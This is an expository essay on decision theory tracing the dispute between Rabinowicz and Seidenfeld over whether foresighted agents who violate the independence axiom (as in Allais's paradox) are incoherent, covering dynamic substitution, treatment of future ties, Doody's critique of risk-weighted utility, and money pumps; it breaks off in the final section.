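# Rabinowicz and Seidenfeld on sophisticated choice and violations of the independence axiom

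## The independence axiom and agents who foresee their own choices

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when she is unsure what will result. She gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and prefers the option with the highest total. The theory rests on a few axioms about preference, and the most disputed is the independence axiom. Many people violate it in simple choices between gambles and see nothing wrong with doing so.

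Defenders of the axiom have often made the practical argument that an agent who violates it will start plans that she later abandons, at a loss to herself. But an agent who foresees her later choices can avoid the loss by never starting a plan that she would abandon. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 1988 that such an agent is still incoherent. Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, replied that Seidenfeld's argument fails, and the two were still exchanging notes about it in 2000.

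### Gambles and the axiom

An agent prefers one option to another when she finds it more desirable or more worthy of choice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). She is indifferent between two options when she finds each at least as good as the other. The options include gambles. XpZ is a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X and Z may themselves be gambles, as when a lottery's prize is a ticket in another lottery.

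In this notation the independence axiom reads:

> XpZ is preferred to YpZ if and only if X is preferred to Y, for any p above zero.

Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, the Swedish version of his main paper on the dispute, explains the idea behind the axiom. Improving one possible result of a gamble improves the gamble, and what that result contributes does not depend on what the agent would get otherwise. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives the example of a coin toss between trips to two countries. Adding spending money to one of the trips makes the toss as a whole more attractive, which hardly anyone would dispute. Rabinowicz remarks that the axiom would be much less controversial, but also drastically weaker, if it did not apply when X and Y are themselves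 gambles.

Its importance comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They combined independence with three other axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can rank any two options, and transitivity that her rankings fit together into one order. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in that order, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The theorem, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, where

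EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

for a gamble that gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂, and so on. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Since the theorem runs in both directions, nobody can drop independence and keep expected utility.

Two ways of breaking the axiom matter for the dispute. In a **strict reversal**, the agent prefers X to Y and yet prefers YpZ to XpZ. In a **violation at indifference**, she finds X and Y equally good and yet prefers one of XpZ and YpZ to the other. (She might also prefer X to Y and be indifferent between the two gambles, which the axiom rules out as well.)

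With some further assumptions, a violation at indifference leads to a strict reversal. Suppose the agent finds A and B equally good but prefers ApC to BpC. If that preference would survive a small enough loss, we can take a small sum of money away from A and call the result A⁻. She then prefers B to A⁻ but still prefers A⁻pC to BpC. Gustafsson, who gives this derivation, assumes that her preferences are transitive, that every strict preference would survive a small enough loss, and that worsening one possible result of a gamble makes the gamble worse.

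### The Allais preferences

The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation in 1953. In Rabinowicz's version, X is $1M for certain, Y is a 10/11 chance of $5M and otherwise nothing, Z is nothing, and p is 0.11. Many people prefer X to Y because they would rather have a certain million than a one-in-eleven risk of getting nothing. XpZ is an 11% chance of $1M, and YpZ is a 10% chance of $5M (11% × 10/11). Many of the same people strictly reverse their preference here and prefer YpZ to XpZ, because the chances are nearly equal and the prize is five times as large.

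No utility function can fit both preferences. With the utility of nothing set at zero, preferring X to Y means that u($1M) is greater than 10/11 of u($5M). Multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives 0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M), so XpZ has a higher expected utility than YpZ.

Allais himself compared four gambles, which Gustafsson sets out in dollars:

| Gamble | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
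| 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| 2 | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| 3 (XpZ) | $1M | $1M | nothing |
| 4 (YpZ) | nothing | $5M | nothing |

The typical pattern is to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Gustafsson points out that this pattern alone is not a strict reversal, because it leaves open how the agent ranks X against Y. The pattern violates the independence axiom however she ranks them. If she prefers X, her choice of gamble 4 over gamble 3 reverses that preference. If she prefers Y, her choice of gamble 1 over gamble 2 reverses that preference, since those gambles mix X and Y with the same 89% chance of $1M. If she is indifferent, both choices violate the axiom at indifference. Rabinowicz's version includes the preference for X over Y from the start.

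An agent with these preferences also violates the axiom in a case of indifference. Let $Y be the sure sum that she finds as good as the gamble Y. Since she prefers a sure $1M to Y, $Y is less than $1M, and so $YpZ, an 11% chance of $Y, is worse than an 11% chance of $1M. She ranks that chance of $1M below YpZ, so she prefers YpZ to $YpZ even though she is indifferent between Y and $Y.

Theorists have long disagreed about whether the Allais preferences are mistaken. A common defence, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that regret makes winning nothing worse for someone who turned down a certain prize than for someone who would probably have won nothing anyway. Some theorists therefore describe the two cases of winning nothing as different outcomes, which removes the conflict with the axiom. Others, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak, replace expected utility with a theory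 that allows the preferences without redescribing the outcomes.

### A plan that the agent abandons

The practical argument for independence rests on what happens over time to a person who acts on such preferences, not on these intuitions. Rabinowicz calls an agent dynamically inconsistent when she adopts a plan, starts on it and then departs from it. She may do so for a good reason, such as an unforeseen event, or because she stops acting sensibly halfway through. Rabinowicz excludes both cases by assuming that the agent knows everything that might happen, acts on her preferences throughout, and keeps those preferences in good order.

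She faces the following decision tree, which resembles one by the philosopher Edward McClennen. She first chooses to go up or down. An event E then occurs with probability 0.11, regardless of what she does, and she does not care about E for its own sake. If she went up, she chooses between X and Y if E occurs, and gets Z if it does not. If she went down, she has no further choice and gets X if E occurs and Z if it does not, plus a small bonus, say $10, in either case.

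| Plan | If E occurs (11%) | If E does not occur (89%) | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then Y | Y | Z | YpZ (best) |
| Down | X plus $10 | Z plus $10 | XpZ plus $10 (second) |
| Up, then X | X | Z | XpZ (worst) |

The ranking in the last column follows from the Allais preferences, provided the bonus is too small to outweigh her preference for YpZ over XpZ. A short-sighted agent chooses the top-ranked plan and goes up, intending to take Y. If E occurs, she has a choice between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million. She prefers the million, so she takes X. She therefore ends up with X if E occurs and Z if it does not. If she had gone down, she would have received the same outcome plus $10, whether or not E occurred.

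Her tastes have not changed. Before she knows whether E will occur, she compares an 11% chance of one prize with a 10% chance of another, and once E has occurred, she compares a certainty with a risk. She could have reported both preferences at the outset. The example therefore looks like an argument against the preferences themselves, because acting on them leaves her worse off, by her own standards, than she could have been.

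Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of short-sightedness. A myopic agent treats each choice as though it were the only one she will ever make. A naive agent compares all the complete plans and starts on the best one without asking whether she will stick to it. Rabinowicz's short-sighted agent is naive in this sense, because she looks ahead but is mistaken about what she herself will do.

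### Choosing with foresight

An agent who avoids that mistake practises sophisticated choice, a term that Rabinowicz traces to the economist Peter Hammond in 1976. She uses backward induction, solving the tree from its last choices to its first. She prefers X to Y, so she predicts that she would choose X at the last choice. Going up would therefore bring her XpZ, while going down would bring her XpZ plus $10, so she goes down. Her reasoning does not use the independence axiom, and she loses nothing by violating it.

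The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces sophisticated choice with the example of Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he foresees that he would otherwise stay with the sirens. Rabinowicz's agent wants the same things throughout, unlike Ulysses, whose wants change when he hears the sirens' song. But both foresee that they could not rely on themselves to complete their best plan, so they settle for the second best.

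Rabinowicz calls a plan **feasible** if the agent can expect to carry it out once she has started it. More exactly, she must be able to make its first move, and backward induction must show that each later move would be a best one when she came to make it. A feasible plan is **admissible** if it is at least as good as every other feasible plan. In the tree, "up, then Y" is not feasible, because she would not take Y when the time came. "Up, then X" and "down" are both feasible, but only "down" is admissible. These definitions give clear results as long as each later choice has a single best move, but it is less clear what she can expect of herself when two moves are tied for best.

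Backward induction is itself open to question. In a long tree, the agent must assume that she would go on choosing rationally, and go on trusting herself to do so, even at points she could reach only through an irrational choice. Rabinowicz dismisses the worry because his trees are short. Gustafsson shows that backward induction doesn't need this assumption in trees where the move it recommends leaves no further choices, as going down does here. If going up were rational, the agent would still be rational at the second choice and would take X. Foreseeing this, she would value going up at XpZ, which is less than she gets by going down, so going up is irrational.

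The sophisticated and short-sighted agents differ over a principle called reduction to normal form. In a normal-form decision problem, the agent chooses only once. She picks a complete plan and then carries it out mechanically, or hands it to a faithful assistant or a robot. According to the principle, a plan is admissible in a tree with several choices if and only if it is admissible in the corresponding problem with one choice. If the agent could hand over her plan, "up, then Y" would be feasible, and she would be right to choose it. The short-sighted agent reasons as though she could. The sophisticated agent rejects the principle because in the tree she will make the second choice herself, and nothing will then prevent her from taking X.

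Sophisticated choice relies on a different principle, separability: what it is rational to do at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Resolute choice, which McClennen defends, gives up separability. A resolute agent adopts the best plan overall and keeps to it even where she would otherwise have preferred to leave it. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) proposes a "wise choice" that combines foresight with some capacity to adapt one's preferences to a plan, and treats neither principle as binding in general.

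### The exchange from 1988 to 2000

The dispute began over which axiom to give up. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, compared theories that drop independence with theories that drop ordering, the requirement that one complete and transitive ranking underlie the agent's choices. According to the *Editors' Note* in *Economics and Philosophy*, he held that giving up independence leads to an incoherence in sequences of choices, which Isaac Levi's way of giving up ordering avoids. The incoherence is that swapping one option for an equally good one can change which plans the sophisticated agent accepts. McClennen, who would rather give up independence, and Hammond, who would give up neither, commented in the same issue. Seidenfeld answered both in his *Rejoinder* (1988).

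Rabinowicz criticised the argument in his 1995 *Journal of Philosophy* article and drew on that article for the Swedish paper, published in *Filosofisk tidskrift* the same year. He presented the case in English under the same title in *On Seidenfeld's Criticism of Sophisticated Violations of the Independence Axiom* (Rabinowicz 1997).

Three short notes followed in a single issue of *Theory and Decision* in 2000. Seidenfeld (2000), in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, considered a violation of independence at indifference and argued that the agent's indifference cannot remain stable as she moves through the tree. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, replied by clarifying what stability means. Seidenfeld (2000), in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, then offered a new construction in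 which two options are both admissible in the same decision although the agent strictly prefers one of them. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, found Seidenfeld's argument much more persuasive than its critics had allowed, and argued that its central issue is how to model an agent's future choices between branches she finds equally good.

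## Seidenfeld's objection: swapping equally good options

Theorists who want to allow the Allais preferences usually drop the independence axiom. Seidenfeld opened his 1988 article by describing this strategy and listing writers who had adopted it, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Mark Machina, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with their prospect theory. He argued that if expected utility theory has to be weakened, we should instead keep independence and give up ordering. Among theories without ordering, he defended only what the *Editors' Note* calls "one specific proposal", that of Isaac Levi.

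### Choosing without a complete ranking

Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, held in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg* that an agent's assessments of expected utility may fail to put her options in any order. In the standard theory, she has one probability function for the possible events and one utility function for the outcomes. Levi allows her to have several of each, because she may be undecided about how likely something is or torn between different values. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, states the resulting rule, which Levi called E-admissibility. An agent may choose an option if at least one of her probability functions, combined with at least one of her utility functions, gives it the highest expected utility of the available options. If she has only one of each, the rule reduces to maximising expected utility.

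Suppose two people must decide together. The first gives option A a utility of 10 and option B a utility of 0, the second gives A 0 and B 10, and both give a compromise C 4. As a group they have both utility functions and every weighted average of the two. They can choose C over A because the second person's function favours it, and C over B because the first person's does. But they cannot choose C when all three options are available, since every weighted average gives either A or B at least 5. If C were worth 6 to each of them, the results for the pairs would be the same, but they could choose C from all three. So what the group can choose from pairs does not determine what it can choose from a longer list, although it would if the group had a single ranking.

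The rule permits the typical choices in Allais's problem without violating independence. Suppose that some of an agent's utility functions give $1M more than 10/11 of the utility of $5M, and others give it less. The first kind rank X above Y and XpZ above YpZ, and the second kind rank Y above X and YpZ above XpZ. She may therefore take the sure million in one choice and the 10% chance of five million in the other. She has no strict preference between the options in either choice, so she has not reversed a preference. But the agent in Seidenfeld's objection has a complete ranking and does reverse a preference.

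### The swap

Seidenfeld's objection uses a decision tree with several choices. Rabinowicz adapted the version below from Seidenfeld's own example and says it illustrates the same problem. As before, X is a sure $1M, Y is a 10/11 chance of $5M, and Z is nothing. The event E again has a probability of 0.11, and ε is a small sum, say $10.

The agent first goes up or down. If she goes up and E occurs, she chooses between X and Y, and if E does not occur, she gets Z. If she goes down and E occurs, she chooses between Y−ε and Z−ε, which are the gamble Y and nothing, each with $10 taken off. If she goes down and E does not occur, she gets Z−ε. She has four plans, listed here from best to worst by her own ranking at the start:

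| Plan | If E occurs (11%) | If E does not occur (89%) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then Y | Y | Z | No, she would take X |
| Down, then Y−ε | Y−ε | Z−ε | Yes |
| Up, then X | X | Z | Yes |
| Down, then Z−ε | Z−ε | Z−ε | No, she would take Y−ε |

Using backward induction, she compares the two feasible plans. "Down, then Y−ε" gives her a 10% chance of $5M, less $10. "Up, then X" gives her an 11% chance of $1M. She prefers the first, so she goes down, intending to take Y−ε if E occurs.

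We now replace Y−ε in the tree with its cash equivalent, $Y−ε. Rabinowicz suggests that $Y might be about $0.6M or $0.7M, but the argument only requires it to be less than $1M. If she reached the second choice on the lower branch, she would find $Y−ε exactly as good as the gamble it replaced, so she would still take it over Z−ε. But going down now gives her an 11% chance of about $650,000, less $10. Going up and taking X gives her more money whether or not E occurs, so she goes up.

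Replacing one option with an equally good one has therefore made an admissible plan inadmissible. This violates the principle of **dynamic substitution**, according to which a plan stays admissible when an option at one of its choice nodes is replaced by an equally good one. (A choice node is a point in the tree where the agent chooses, and a chance node is a point where an event such as E determines what happens.) Seidenfeld regards dynamic substitution as a condition of coherence for anyone who makes a series of choices. The principle has some intuitive appeal, because an agent who violates it lets her present choice depend on which of two options will be available later, even though she knows she would be equally satisfied with either when she came to choose it.

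Rabinowicz explains that Seidenfeld blames this result on the violation of independence, not on backward induction. An agent who uses backward induction but satisfies independence goes up in both trees. If she prefers X to Y, independence requires her to prefer XpZ to YpZ, so she had no reason to go down even before the swap. If she prefers Y to X, she can go up and expect to take Y, which is the best plan in either tree. If she is indifferent, going up is worth as much as YpZ, which is still better than the same gamble less $10.

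Levi's agent also avoids the problem, as long as we count two options as equally good for her only when they have the same expected utility under every combination of her probability and utility functions. Replacing one such option with another doesn't change the expected utility of any plan under any combination, so she may choose the same plans as before. The two people in the earlier example may choose either A or B, but the options are not equally good for them in this sense, so dynamic substitution does not apply to A and B.

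### Regret about going down

Seidenfeld also objected that, in the tree before the swap, an agent who goes down is certain to regret it once she learns whether E occurred. If E did not occur, she has lost $10 that she would have kept by going up. If E did occur, she must choose between Y−ε and Z−ε, both of which she finds worse than either X or Y, the options she would have had on the upper branch. She can foresee all this before her first move.

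Rabinowicz finds this embarrassing, to say the least, but thinks she could perhaps live with it. He cites McClennen's answer in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that the regret is unavoidable but need not last. If E occurs, she takes the gamble Y−ε and will probably win five million, less $10. She knows she would not have won so much by going up, because she would have taken the sure million instead.

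Compared with going up and taking X, she ends up about $4M richer in 10% of cases, $1M worse off in the 1% where she loses the gamble, and $10 worse off in the other 89%. Her regret therefore lasts in nine cases out of ten, though nearly always over a trivial sum. She accepted these odds when she ranked the plans at the start, so someone who finds the ranking reasonable may not be troubled by the regret. Seidenfeld's main objection concerns the change in her choice after the swap, so it does not depend on regret.

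### McClennen's charge of begging the question

McClennen (1988), in *Ordering and Independence*, questioned whether an agent who violates independence has any reason to accept dynamic substitution. As Rabinowicz presents the objection, anyone with the Allais preferences already rejects the more familiar principle that a plan stays admissible when an outcome at a chance node is replaced by an equally good one. She finds Y and $Y equally good, but she prefers an 11% chance of Y to an 11% chance of $Y. If swapping equally good options at chance nodes can change which plans are admissible, swapping them at choice nodes might too, and to assume otherwise would beg the question against her.

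The two principles are indeed very close in this tree. The agent would never take Z−ε at the second choice on the lower branch, so we could remove it without affecting what she expects to do. She would then have no choice there. The gamble Y−ε would follow directly if E occurred, and replacing it with $Y−ε would be a swap at a chance node. Someone who thinks that swap can reasonably affect the agent's first move is unlikely to change their mind just because the original tree also contains an option the agent would never take.

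A defender of Seidenfeld could reply that dynamic substitution is plausible in its own right, and that every valid argument has premises strong enough to yield its conclusion. But that reply would leave the two sides with conflicting intuitions. Seidenfeld instead tried to prove dynamic substitution from assumptions that the sophisticated agent already accepts.

### Seidenfeld's proof

Seidenfeld gave the proof in his *Rejoinder*, and it has three premises:

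- **Preference stability:** the agent's preferences between options do not change as she moves through the tree. Two options that are equally good for her at the start are still equally good when she comes to choose between them.
- **Ordering:** her choices from every set of feasible plans rest on one fixed, complete and transitive ranking.
- **Backward induction:** this determines which plans are feasible. Seidenfeld calls the premise "dynamic feasibility".

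Let m and n be two equally good options. Let M and N be two plans that are identical except at one choice node, where M takes m and N takes n. The proof, which Rabinowicz quotes at length, then goes as follows:

1. Imagine a decision in which the agent can start on M or N, or choose a third plan that is worse than either. Since m and n are equally good, both are admissible at the node where she chooses between them. M and N are otherwise identical, so by backward induction both are admissible at the start, while the third plan is not. By ordering, two plans that are both admissible in the same decision are equally good. M and N are therefore equally good.
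2. Ordering requires indifference to be transitive: if M is as good as N, and N is as good as a further plan, then M is as good as that plan too. We can therefore make one equal swap after another, at different choice nodes, and the final plan will be as good as the first.
3. By ordering, if one of several equally good plans is admissible, so are the others. An equal swap at a choice node therefore never changes whether a plan is admissible, which is what dynamic substitution says.

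In the running example, m is the gamble Y−ε and n is the cash amount $Y−ε. Suppose the lower branch offers a choice between them if E occurs and gives Z−ε if it does not, and the only alternative to going down is a certain loss of $20. At the second choice, the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the cash. By the first step, "down, then Y−ε" and "down, then $Y−ε" are therefore both admissible at the start, and so equally good.

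Ordering then implies that the two plans are also equally good in the original trees, where only one of them is available at a time. If they are equally good in one fixed ranking, they must both be better than "up, then X", both worse than it, or both equal to it. But the agent ranks the first above "up, then X" and the second below it. If the proof is valid, her preferences are inconsistent with the three premises taken together.

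That would answer McClennen's charge in the case of the sophisticated agent. She uses backward induction, she ranks all her plans, and her defenders insist that her preferences do not change along the way. She would therefore be committed to dynamic substitution whether or not she found it plausible, and Seidenfeld would not have to assume it. The proof would not apply to the resolute agent that McClennen favours, who keeps to a plan even where she would abandon it if she used backward induction, or to Levi's agent, who rejects ordering. Rabinowicz thinks that the sophisticated agent can escape the objection. He looks for the mistake in the first step, where Seidenfeld moves from two equally good options at a later choice to two admissible plans at the start.

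## Rabinowicz's reply and the dispute over future ties

The first step of Seidenfeld's proof depends on what an agent may assume now about a later choice between two equally good options. The decision imagined in the proof contains such a tie, although the trees in his objection do not. The agent can infer by backward induction that the two options would be tied for best, but not which one she would take.

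Rabinowicz examines the step with a small tree. The agent first decides whether to start or stop. She gets nothing (Z) if she stops, or if she starts and E does not occur. If she starts and E occurs, she chooses between the gamble Y (a 10/11 chance of $5M) and its cash equivalent $Y, again about $650,000. The plans "start, then Y" and "start, then $Y" differ only in a choice between two options she finds equally good. According to Seidenfeld's first step, both plans are therefore admissible at the start.

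Rabinowicz calls this inference a non sequitur. The conclusion about the two plans depends on how the agent expects to deal with the tie, and he argues that no plausible expectation makes the proof work.

### If she keeps to the plan she started

Suppose the agent follows a plan as long as she has no positive reason to leave it. Rabinowicz adds this assumption to backward induction by splitting the problem into two versions. In one, she assumes that she would take Y if E occurred, and in the other, that she would take $Y. A plan is feasible if each of its later moves is optimal in every version in which she follows the plan for as long as backward induction allows. Both plans are feasible because, whichever she had started, she could do no better at the last choice than to complete it.

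But at the start she prefers YpZ to $YpZ, so only "start, then Y" is admissible, and Seidenfeld's first step fails. The later tie shows that she could carry out either plan, but not how she ranks them before she knows whether E will occur. An agent who satisfied the independence axiom would have to rank them equally, but the proof was supposed to work without assuming the axiom.

The economist Geir Asheim had developed a similar treatment of ties at about the same time, but Rabinowicz suspects that Seidenfeld would not accept it. There is some reason for doubt, since a sophisticated agent looks only at what she can still reach. Once E has occurred, her earlier plan to take Y gives her no reason to take it, and she has no reason to take $Y either. Keeping to the plan is a habit that her preferences allow but do not require, and she can rely on it in planning only if she knows she has it.

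### If she picks at random

An agent who cannot count on such a habit might treat her later choice as random, with each option equally likely. She then cannot expect to complete either "start, then Y" or "start, then $Y", because she might take the other option. She can decide in advance only on the incomplete plan of starting and, if E occurs, taking one or the other. Since neither complete plan is feasible, neither is admissible, and the first step fails again.

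This result depends largely on the strict definition of feasibility. Starting is clearly better than stopping with nothing, so a defender of Seidenfeld could object that the definition should not exclude every complete plan that begins that way. Rabinowicz therefore considers a weaker definition.

### If a plan need only be one she might complete

On the weaker definition, a plan is feasible if the agent might carry it out once she had started it, whatever chance events occur, so both plans now qualify. But it would be odd to value a plan as if she were certain to complete it when she may well abandon it halfway. Rabinowicz proposes that she value it by what starting it would lead to. Here both plans lead to the same gamble, with a 5% chance of $5M, a 5.5% chance of $Y, and otherwise nothing. Both are better than stopping, so both are admissible, and Seidenfeld's first step holds.

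The rest of the proof relies on ordering, and therefore on one fixed ranking of plans. Rabinowicz shows the problem by improving the third plan, so that stopping now gives the agent an 11% chance of $Y plus a guaranteed $10. We can then compare the full tree with two smaller ones, each missing one of the options at the later choice.

| Available if E occurs | What starting leads to | Does she start? |
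|---|---|---|
| Y and $Y | 5% chance of $5M, 5.5% chance of $Y | Yes |
| $Y only | 11% chance of $Y | No |
| Y only | 10% chance of $5M | Yes |

Rabinowicz assumes, plausibly, that she prefers the gamble in the first row to stopping, since the gamble pays about $286,000 on average and stopping pays about $71,500. The plan "start, then $Y" is admissible in the first row but not in the second, although we only removed a different plan. No fixed ranking of plans can produce both results. The last two rows also violate dynamic substitution, because swapping $Y for the equally good Y changes whether she may start.

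She still chooses according to a fixed ranking of gambles. She ranks the gamble in the first row above stopping, and stopping above an 11% chance of $Y. Her ranking of plans varies because the same plan leads to different gambles in different trees. If she satisfied independence, the three gambles in the middle column would be equally good, and removing an option would make no difference. So in trees like this one, it is reasonable to demand a fixed ranking of plans only from someone who already satisfies the axiom. Rabinowicz concludes that she should give up dynamic substitution.

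### The notes of 2000

Seidenfeld responded that Rabinowicz had neglected one of the proof's premises, preference stability. In the first of the three notes, Seidenfeld considers an agent who ranks all her options and is indifferent between the gambles a and b, but prefers an even chance of f or b to an even chance of f or a. This violates independence at indifference, like her preference for YpZ over $YpZ. He argues that if she uses backward induction, her preference between the two mixtures must change how she ranks a and b at certain choice nodes, so her indifference is unstable. Since the proof applies only to agents with stable preferences, a tree in which the indifference does not last would not be a counterexample.

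The argument uses tie-breaking rules, which Seidenfeld considers necessary for revealing indifference even in a single choice. Someone who sees the agent take Y when she could have had $Y cannot tell whether she preferred Y or was indifferent and had to choose one. This might bear on stability in Rabinowicz's tree. If she always breaks the tie in favour of Y, because that completes the plan she liked best at the start, she behaves much like someone who has come to prefer Y.

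But a preference differs from a habit of breaking ties, because an agent would give up something to satisfy a preference. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, draw a similar distinction for agents who would rather bet on known chances than on unknown ones. They assume that an agent who prefers one option to another would still prefer it after a small enough penalty. An agent who uses the difference between known and unknown chances only to break ties is not ambiguity-averse in their sense, since some expected utility maximisers would behave the same way. By that standard, the agent who takes Y to complete her plan is still indifferent between Y and the cash, provided that she would take the cash if it were one dollar more.

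Rabinowicz answered in the second note by clarifying what preference stability means. It matters a great deal which preferences have to stay the same, and the third note helps to separate them. There, Seidenfeld describes the independence axiom in terms of **called-off acts**. A called-off act takes effect only if a certain event occurs, like a bet on a match that is void if it rains. YpZ can be described as a called-off act in which the agent gets Y if E occurs, and otherwise the gamble is off and she gets Z. A constant act gives her the same thing whether or not E occurs. A hypothetical act is one that she assesses now on the supposition that E occurs.

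Three assumptions then connect what she prefers at the start with what she will prefer later:

- **Independence:** she ranks two called-off acts in the same way as the corresponding constant acts. If she prefers X to Y outright, she prefers XpZ to YpZ.
- **Neutral events:** she does not care about E for its own sake, so she ranks X and Y outright in the same way as on the supposition that E occurs.
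- **Stability:** she ranks X and Y on that supposition in the same way as she will rank them once E has occurred.

An agent with the Allais preferences breaks only the first connection. She prefers the certain million to the gamble outright, on the supposition that E occurs, and after E has occurred. Her preferences are stable in this sense even though she ranks the called-off acts the opposite way. If stability also required her initial ranking of two plans to match her later ranking of what remained of them, no one with the Allais preferences could have stable preferences. The proof would then in effect assume independence, and McClennen's charge of begging the question would apply again.

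Seidenfeld uses the three connections to argue that violating independence leads to an inconsistency. He constructs two called-off acts that are both admissible in the same sequential decision, although the agent strictly prefers one of them. That would be a serious problem for someone who claims to choose by a single ranking, because an option ranked below another available one should not be admissible.

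Rabinowicz's tree, where "Y if E occurs" and "$Y if E occurs" are also called-off acts, shows how much the treatment of ties matters to a charge of inconsistency. The agent strictly prefers the act with Y. If she keeps to her plans, only that act is admissible. If she picks at random and values each plan by what starting it leads to, both are admissible, but starting either leads to the same gamble. To find an inconsistency in this tree, a critic would have to count both plans as admissible because she might complete either, yet value each as though she were certain to complete it.

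### What an unpredictable tie costs

Katie Steele also treats the modelling of future ties as the central issue. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, she defends the force of Seidenfeld's argument but discusses how one might resist it. She thinks the argument matters most to people who are unmoved by the threat of a sure loss, because they need another basis for choosing between Levi's theory and theories that relax independence, such as cumulative prospect theory.

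The agent need not treat a tie as an even chance. In his *Rejoinder*, Seidenfeld had suggested representing an agent's uncertainty about her own later choice by a set of probabilities. He was discussing an agent who lacks a preference between her later options, and Steele considers the same approach for one who is indifferent between them. In the tree with the improved third plan, the probability that she takes Y could then be anything from zero to one. She does better to start if it is close to one and to stop if it is close to zero. She would therefore have no settled ranking of her two first moves, although she can rank every gamble with definite probabilities. This would be awkward for anyone who gave up independence to keep ordering.

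Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, shows that even the simple assumption of a random pick can have strange results. His target is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which permits violations of independence. The agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in turn. Expected utility theory multiplies each improvement by the probability p of getting at least that much. Buchak's theory multiplies it by r(p), where r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. For a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, which has probability p,

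> REU = u(x₁) + r(p) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)).

Doody uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements and so makes the agent cautious.

She thinks that a horse has a 25% chance of winning. A bet on the horse gives her 4 units of utility if it wins and 2 if it loses, and a bet against it gives her 1 if it wins and 3 if it loses. The two bets are equally good for her:

- Bet on the horse: 2 + (1/4)² × 2 = 2.125
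- Bet against the horse: 1 + (3/4)² × 2 = 2.125
- Coin flip between the bets: 1 + (7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)² ≈ 2.031

So she is indifferent between the bets but would rather have either of them than let a coin decide. This violates independence at indifference, as in the cases Seidenfeld considered in his first note of 2000. A coin flip that gives her the bet against the horse either way is worth 2.125, and replacing one side with the equally good bet on the horse lowers its value. Doody finds it hard to see what extra risk she is avoiding, since the coin flip between the two bets has the same average payoff and variance as each bet.

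He then puts her in front of two doors, assuming for simplicity that a dollar is worth one unit of utility. Door 1 leads to a choice of three prizes: the two bets and $2.125 in cash. Door 2 leads to $2.0625. If she thinks she is equally likely to pick any of the three prizes, opening Door 1 is worth exactly 2 to her, so she opens Door 2. Yet she prefers every prize behind Door 1 to the one she gets, and she could have had $2.125 for certain by opening Door 1 and taking the cash. She violates what Doody calls Menu Superiority, the principle that if you prefer every item on one menu to every item on another, you should prefer to choose from the first.

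The value of Door 1 also depends on how she would pick. She might consider one prize first and either take it or move on to the other two. She would pick at random from the remaining pair, which makes any such pair worth less than 2.125 to her, so she would take whichever prize she considered first. If she knows which prize that would be, she should open Door 1. If she thinks it is equally likely to be any of the three, the value of Door 1 falls back to 2.

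She might instead compare two prizes first, then compare the winner with the third. Door 1 is then worth 2.078 if the prize she leaves for last is the cash or the bet on the horse, but 2.031 if it is the bet against the horse. Since Door 2 is worth 2.0625, even the order of comparison can change which door she should open. Doody concludes that the theory gives the menu no stable value and that we should reject the theory.

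Doody says his argument resembles Seidenfeld's but differs in some key respects. He relies on Menu Superiority instead of dynamic substitution, and on the principle that the order in which an agent considers the items on a menu should not affect what it is rational for her to do.

Menu Superiority is attractive, but a defender of Buchak could object to it much as McClennen objected to dynamic substitution. If the agent picks at random, opening Door 1 is a gamble whose prizes include further gambles. The principle then implies that this gamble is better than a sure sum whenever each of its prizes is better than that sum. This implication follows from independence, so someone who rejects independence for gambles on gambles may reject it too. The case also affects only some agents who violate the axiom. A violator who found a random mixture of equally good gambles just as good as each of them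 would open Door 1.

Even Doody's agent would open Door 1 if she kept to her plans in the way Rabinowicz first described. She could plan to take the cash, see that she would have no reason to change her mind, and value Door 1 at 2.125. Doody treats settling the later choice in advance as resolute choice, which can require an agent to act against her later preferences. Here she would only have to stick to her plan when every alternative was equally good. But she would need a reason to expect that she would stick to it, and her indifference between the prizes is not such a reason.

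## Money pumps against agents who plan ahead

An agent who violates independence and plans ahead will sometimes pay for something she could have had free. Rabinowicz concedes this and illustrates it with a decision tree in which no two options are equally good, so the result does not depend on how she deals with ties.

The agent first goes up or down. If she goes up, she chooses between X (a sure $1M) and Y (a 10/11 chance of $5M) if E occurs, and gets nothing otherwise. If she goes down, she pays $10, then gets Y if E occurs and nothing otherwise.

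| Plan | What it gives her | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then Y | 10% chance of $5M | No, she would take X |
| Down | 10% chance of $5M, less $10 | Yes |
| Up, then X | 11% chance of $1M | Yes |

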